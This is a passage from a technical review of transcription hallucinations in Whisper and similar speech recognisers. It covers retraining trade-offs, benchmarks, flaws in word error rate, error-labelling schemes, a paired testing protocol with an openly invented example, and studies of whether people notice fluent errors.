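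In *AURA*, Shankar, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off with a different method. They kept Whisper's weights fixed and trained small adjustments to its cross-attention, again using only non-speech audio. One version applied the same adjustments at every step, while the other strengthened them when the model's attention to the audio looked unreliable, for example because it was spread thinly over the recording or had jumped suddenly.

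After five passes, both versions wrote text on fewer than 5% of city noises, compared with 89% for the original, and their error rates on clear speech stayed close to 2%. After 25 passes, both were below 1% on noise, but the error rate on speech had risen to 15.2% with the fixed adjustments and 4.4% with the variable ones. Choosing when to intervene considerably reduced the loss of accuracy on speech, but both versions still lost some.

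When a model learns to stay silent, the drop in its word error rate can also be mistaken for better transcription of speech. Shankar and colleagues report that retraining large-v3 cut the word error rate from 12.4% to 8.2% on a collection of TED talks in which 21% of the segments had empty reference transcripts. On the segments with speech, the rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.4%.

### Testing silence and speech together

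A model that never writes anything gets a perfect score on noise, so a useful benchmark must also test speech. Zolkepli built a benchmark that includes 1,810 clips without speech, 1,440 clips with a known number of repetitions, and 6,267 clips in which synthetic voices say the stock phrases that Whisper tends to invent. A model should transcribe "thank you for watching" when a voice says it, but output nothing when the clip contains only room tone.

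He tested three of OpenAI's models and two versions that Mesolitica, a Malaysian company, had retrained on data that included non-speech audio. The last column gives the character error rate for a typical language among 58.

| Model | Words on room tone | Words on other non-speech sounds | Spoken phrases recovered | Character error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| large-v2 | 85.7% | 98.8% | 63.6% | 9.7% |
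| large-v3 | 61.9% | 89.9% | 69.8% | 7.5% |
| turbo | 59.5% | 80.7% | 68.0% | 7.8% |
| Malaysian large-v2 | 35.7% | 76.0% | 31.3% | 105.1% |
| Malaysian turbo | 16.7% | 9.3% | 41.1% | 125.9% |

Models that wrote less over music and other non-speech audio also tended to recover fewer spoken phrases, with a correlation of +0.63. Malaysian turbo, which wrote the least over such audio, returned nothing for 58% of the clips with real repetition. It also still looped, and on the worst 5% of those clips it wrote more than 73 times as many repeats as the recording contained.

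The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because with only five models, chance would produce one at least this strong about a quarter of the time. Among OpenAI's three models the pattern is reversed, since large-v2 wrote the most over noise and recovered the fewest phrases. The overall trend comes from the two Malaysian models, which had also lost most of their ability in other languages. The spoken phrases cover 83 languages, so that loss probably explains much of these models' poor recovery.

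### Teaching both answers

Zolkepli's retraining experiments are more informative because they isolate the effect of the training data. He argues that training on silence teaches a model to suppress certain phrases without teaching it to recognize when someone actually says them. Models trained on Whisper's own transcripts have the same gap, because developers usually filter out the hallucinated transcripts first, which also removes examples that could teach the new model to stay silent. The effect of that filtering isn't clear-cut, though, since Wang and colleagues cite a finding that Distil-Whisper, which was trained this way, hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

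To fix this, he included both answers in the training data. He retrained large-v3 twice with each of 33 combinations of settings. Both runs used noise, music and silence with empty transcripts, along with some ordinary speech and clips of real repetition. The second run added 22,845 clips of synthetic voices saying the stock phrases.

Adding the spoken phrases reduced invented words on real recordings without speech in 31 of the 33 pairs, and raised phrase recovery in 32. Without them, no run recovered more than 60.2% of the phrases, while the original model recovered 69.8%. None of the 66 runs deleted more than 0.6% of the clips with real repetition, probably because the training data showed the models how to transcribe it.

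For the checkpoint that Zolkepli considers best, words on room tone fell from 61.9% of clips to 2.4%, and phrase recovery rose from 69.8% to 82.7%. There are only 42 room-tone clips, so the first figure represents a fall from 26 clips to one. The comparison with its twin, which had the same settings but no spoken phrases, is more revealing:

| Measure | Original large-v3 | Without spoken phrases | With spoken phrases |
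|---|---|---|---|
| Words on real recordings without speech | 99.9% | 15.0% | 47.8% |
| Spoken phrases recovered | 69.8% | 51.1% | 82.7% |
| Word error rate, English | 3.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| Mean character error rate, 58 languages | 30.5% | 68.0% | 39.8% |

This pair is one of the two exceptions. Adding the spoken phrases made the model much better at transcribing them, but it also wrote words on three times as many recordings without speech as its twin did. Compared with the original, the best checkpoint improved on both counts. Compared with a model trained mainly to be quiet, it gave up some silence for accuracy. Training on both answers eases the trade-off without removing it. (The original's 99.9% isn't a typical rate, because Zolkepli had collected these recordings by looking for failures.)

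It is also uncertain whether the phrases themselves made the difference, because adding them reduced the share of clips with empty transcripts from 77% to 47% and brought in speech from many more languages. A third set of runs, using the same number of clips of other sentences instead, would show whether any additional speech has the same effect. The voices in the phrase test were synthetic too, and Zolkepli acknowledges that the models may have learned something about the speech generator.

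The practical advantage of retraining is that the change stays with the model wherever it runs. vLLM, a production system, exposes none of Whisper's three thresholds and lacks the setting that controls whether the model uses earlier text as context. Developers who use vLLM can still add a separate speech detector or a phrase filter, but they can't rely on Whisper's built-in tests.

The side effects of retraining also remain in the model. Every retrained version made more errors than the original across the 58 languages, while accuracy on English barely changed in most runs. A company that tested the new model only in English could deploy it without noticing that its transcripts in other languages had worsened.

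## Measuring whether one error has replaced another

Testing in only one language can hide the harm a change does. Relying on word error rate can also hide it, because the measure weights every wrong word equally and a loop can contain hundreds of them.

Suppose a woman says "The ferry leaves at nine so bring a warm coat", which is ten words. Here are three possible transcripts:

| Transcript | Wrong words | Word error rate | Spoken words kept |
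|---|---|---|---|
| All ten words, then "warm coat" 20 more times | 40 inserted | 400% | 10 |
| "Thanks for watching and please subscribe to our channel today" | 10 substituted | 100% | 0 |
| Nothing | 10 deleted | 100% | 0 |

A fallback that replaced the loop with the message about subscribing would cut the error rate to a quarter and lose everything she said.

Word error rate is also a poor measure of how often a recogniser invents text. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to compare recognisers' output with correct transcripts. Whisper large-v3 had almost the same word error rate on court proceedings (18.8%) as on medical consultations (19.2%), but it hallucinated in 15.4% of the court clips and 4.5% of the medical ones. On air traffic control recordings, its word error rate was 65.3%, partly because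 the scoring penalised "23" where the reference had "two three", but it hallucinated in 17.6% of those clips, only slightly more than in the court clips.

### Counting insertions and repeated phrases

A simple improvement is to report the parts of the word error rate separately. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2023), in *Distil-Whisper*, did this for their smaller version of Whisper. The insertion error rate is the number of inserted words divided by the number of words in the reference. They also counted repeated five-word sequences, or 5-grams. These are averages over four collections of long recordings:

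| Model | Repeated 5-grams | Insertions | Substitutions | Deletions | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2 | 7,971 | 4.8% | 18.9% | 4.6% | 28.3% |
| Whisper large-v2 | 23,792 | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.5% | 11.7% |
| Distil-Whisper large-v2 | 18,503 | 2.1% | 5.3% | 4.2% | 11.6% |

Gandhi and colleagues conclude that Distil-Whisper hallucinates less than Whisper. Its insertion rate was 1.2 points lower and it produced 22% fewer repeated sequences, but its substitution rate was 1.4 points higher. An invented sentence that replaces a spoken one counts mostly as substitutions, as the ferry example shows, so the insertion rate can fall when inventions replace loops. The extra substitutions are more likely to be ordinary misrecognized words, since the smaller model's decoder has only two layers instead of 32, but these figures alone can't confirm that.

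The 5-gram count includes phrases that speakers really did repeat, so a worse transcript can score better on this measure by garbling them. Wav2Vec2 almost never loops, yet it still produced nearly 8,000 repeats. The count would probably have been higher if Wav2Vec2 had not got about 24% of the spoken words wrong or left them out. If those errors were independent, it would transcribe five spoken words in a row correctly 26% of the time, compared with 64% for Whisper large-v2.

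Neither measure helps much in finding invented text. The 5-gram count did no better than chance on the annotated earnings calls described earlier. On the same calls, Jasiński and colleagues report an AUC of 81.2% for the insertion rate, only slightly above the 80.6% for plain word error rate.

*Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), which describes AssemblyAI's Universal-1 recogniser, counts runs of consecutive errors per hour of audio instead. A run of five or more inserted or substituted words is a fabrication, and a run of five or more deleted words is an omission. The 40 looped words in the ferry example would count as one fabrication, so a long loop can't dominate the total. Universal-1 had 22% fewer long errors overall than a rival, Canary-1B, but 10% more omissions, which a combined count would have hidden.

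This method still can't distinguish a loop from an invention, and it misses short inventions, which are very common. *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), which produced the earnings-call annotations, found that on average a recogniser's ten most frequent invented phrases made up 55% of its hallucinations. Typical examples were "you", "thank you" and "okay".

### Classifying the errors

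Newer frameworks try to describe what kind of mistake a recogniser has made. Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, introduced one called SHALLOW, which gives each transcript four scores. They cover the words themselves, their sound, their grammar and their meaning. The word-level, or lexical, score is normally

$$LF = 0.5\,r_i + 0.3\,r_s + 0.2\,r_d$$

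where the three ratios are for inserted, substituted and deleted words. In the paper's worked examples, the insertion ratio uses the length of the output and the other two use the length of the reference. The ferry loop therefore scores 0.5 × 40/50 = 0.40, the invented message 0.30 and the empty transcript 0.20. Lower is better, so this score makes the same bad exchange look like an improvement and rates silence best of all.

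The meaning score is more useful than the word error rate for finding inventions. When a recogniser turned "I can not rotate my neck" into "I can rotate my neck", the word error rate was about 16% and the meaning score was 61 out of 100, where higher is worse. Writing "light headed" for "lightheaded" gave a word error rate of 67% but a meaning score of only 9.

The choice of score matters most on difficult audio, where fallbacks also tend to run. The correlation between the lexical and meaning scores was 0.94 at a word error rate of about 10%, but −0.45 at 90%, where a change that improved one score could easily worsen the other. SHALLOW has no separate score for loops, and Koudounas and colleagues acknowledge that no single set of weights suits every use.

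Atwany and colleagues give repetition its own category, called oscillation, alongside hallucinations, phonetic errors and output in the wrong language. But some outputs belong in two categories. One recogniser transcribed a sentence about a musician leaving a band as "The first is the oldest, which is also the oldest", then kept repeating "the oldest". Human judges and the language model both labelled this a hallucination, although it is also a loop. The judges agreed with each other 71% of the time and with the model 60%, on a set made up mostly of very poor transcripts. Automatic labels are therefore too unreliable to determine whether a fallback has helped in a few dozen cases.

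The HALAS annotators used a better scheme for labelling mixed cases. They marked invented text as a hallucination, repetition of something the speaker had said as looping, and repetition of something invented as a looping hallucination. Two people listened to each clip, and a third settled disagreements. The first two initially agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They judged the text against the audio because the published transcripts were often wrong. A test of fallbacks would need to add a label for omissions, which the scheme lacks, and clips without speech, which the annotators excluded.

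### Testing the same inputs with the rule on and off

A sound test changes only the fallback and examines what happens to each input:

1. Decode every input with the rule off and again with it on. Keep the model, the beam width and all other settings the same.
2. Record where the rule fired. A repetition penalty acts at every step, so for penalties, pick out the inputs whose output changed.
3. Have people compare both outputs with the source, without telling them which is which. They should label loops, inventions and omissions separately and allow more than one label per output.
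4. Repeat the run several times if the rule uses random sampling, and report how much the results vary.
5. Label a random sample of the remaining inputs too, to find failures that the rule missed.

Whisper passes text from one window to the next, so a retry can change later windows that did not trigger the fallback rule. A tester can turn off this carryover to isolate the retry's effect on its own window, then turn it back on and compare whole recordings to measure the effect on later text.

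Running the same 20 segments five times shows how much luck affects the result for each segment, but it doesn't show how the rule handles other segments.

An average over all inputs dilutes the rule's effect. If the rule fires on 2% of segments and raises the share of those containing invented text by 30 percentage points, the overall share rises by only 0.6 points. This is one reason the unchanged averages in OpenAI's benchmark are such weak evidence about the effect of its retries.

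### An invented example

In this made-up example, a tester transcribes 1,000 ten-word segments, and the rule fires on 20 of them. With the rule off, 18 of those 20 transcripts are loops. The other two are correct transcripts of people repeating themselves, which the rule wrongly classified as loops.

| Result | 20 segments, rule off | 20 segments, rule on | All 1,000, rule off | All 1,000, rule on |
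|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | 18 (90%) | 2 (10%) | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Invention | 0 (0%) | 6 (30%) | 4.0% | 4.6% |
| Omission | 0 (0%) | 4 (20%) | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Faithful | 2 (10%) | 8 (40%) | 91.2% | 91.8% |

In the paired outputs, seven of the 18 loops became faithful transcripts, six became inventions, three became omissions and two remained loops. One of the two correct transcripts lost its real repetition and became the fourth omission. The rule removed 89% of the loops but recovered the speech in only 39% of them, and in half of them it replaced the loop with a less visible error.

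Word error rate would make the rule look excellent. Suppose each loop contains all ten spoken words followed by 40 extra ones, each of the six inventions replaces all ten words, and each of the four omissions leaves out five. If the other 980 segments contain 500 errors in both runs, the rate falls from 12.2% to 6.6%, but the number of spoken words missing from the 20 segments rises from 0 to 80.

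The overall invention rate could also be misleading. If the tester had used a different set of 1,000 segments for each setting, chance alone would typically shift the rate by about 0.9 points, more than the real increase of 0.6. Using the same segments removes that noise, but with only 18 loops, the true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 20% and 61%. Measuring it to within ten points would take around 90 loops, or about 5,000 segments if loops stay equally common.

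### Who notices each kind of error

The harm also depends on whether anyone catches the mistake. No study seems to have directly compared repetition loops with invented content, but machine translation studies have made a similar comparison between clumsy wording and fluent mistranslation.

Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people a series of translations. The fourth was good, clumsy, or fluent but misleading, depending on the group. After the clumsy one, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31. After the misleading one, trust barely changed, even though participants then saw a correct human translation. This was a pilot study with a single example of each error, and some readers may not have realised that they had been misled. Still, the result suggests that fluent errors do little to make people wary.

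In a larger experiment on whether people notice such errors, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, asked 452 museum visitors to find a lost item using translated Spanish messages. In one message, the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation began "Write letters and signs", which directed readers to a wall of sticky notes instead of a decorated floor.

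Visitors who knew Spanish well noticed both clumsy wording and changes of meaning. Those who knew some Spanish noticed only the clumsy wording, and those who knew none noticed neither. Someone who reads a transcript without the recording is in much the same position as a visitor who knew no Spanish. But a long loop is far more obvious than the clumsy phrases in this experiment, so even that reader would probably notice one.

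People who know what happened can catch some inventions. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* found one invention in an audit of 50 AI drafts, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed it, and the least experienced left it in, but one invention is far too few to establish a detection rate. The audit also found six omissions. Most were probably minor, because the physicians' own handwritten or typed notes left out the same items 58% of the time.

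Surveys can't show whether one error has replaced another, because people can report only the errors they notice. *Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British doctors whose software drafts notes from consultations. Of the users, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation, while 16% corrected a tenth of it or less. The survey can't show whether this second group's notes had fewer errors or the doctors checked them less carefully.

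Software can catch long loops with a compression test, but it has difficulty detecting short, fluent inventions. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, detected the inventions in HALAS poorly, with an AUC of no more than 62%. The language-model detector that Jasiński and colleagues tested found only 40% of single-word inventions, even when it had the correct transcript for comparison.

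Many of those single words do little damage, so a test should record severity as well as frequency. GPT-4o mini rated many of the hallucinations in HALAS as harmless fillers, but even for the recognisers with the mildest errors, it rated more than a quarter as changing or contradicting the meaning.

In the invented example, an editor who notices every loop can replay and correct all 18 segments with the rule off. With the rule on, the editor replays only the two remaining loops and may miss ten inventions and omissions. The rule could still be useful for a searchable archive of old broadcasts, because six more faithful segments make more speech easy to find and read. For a medical record, 18 obvious failures would be safer than six plausible sentences that no patient said.
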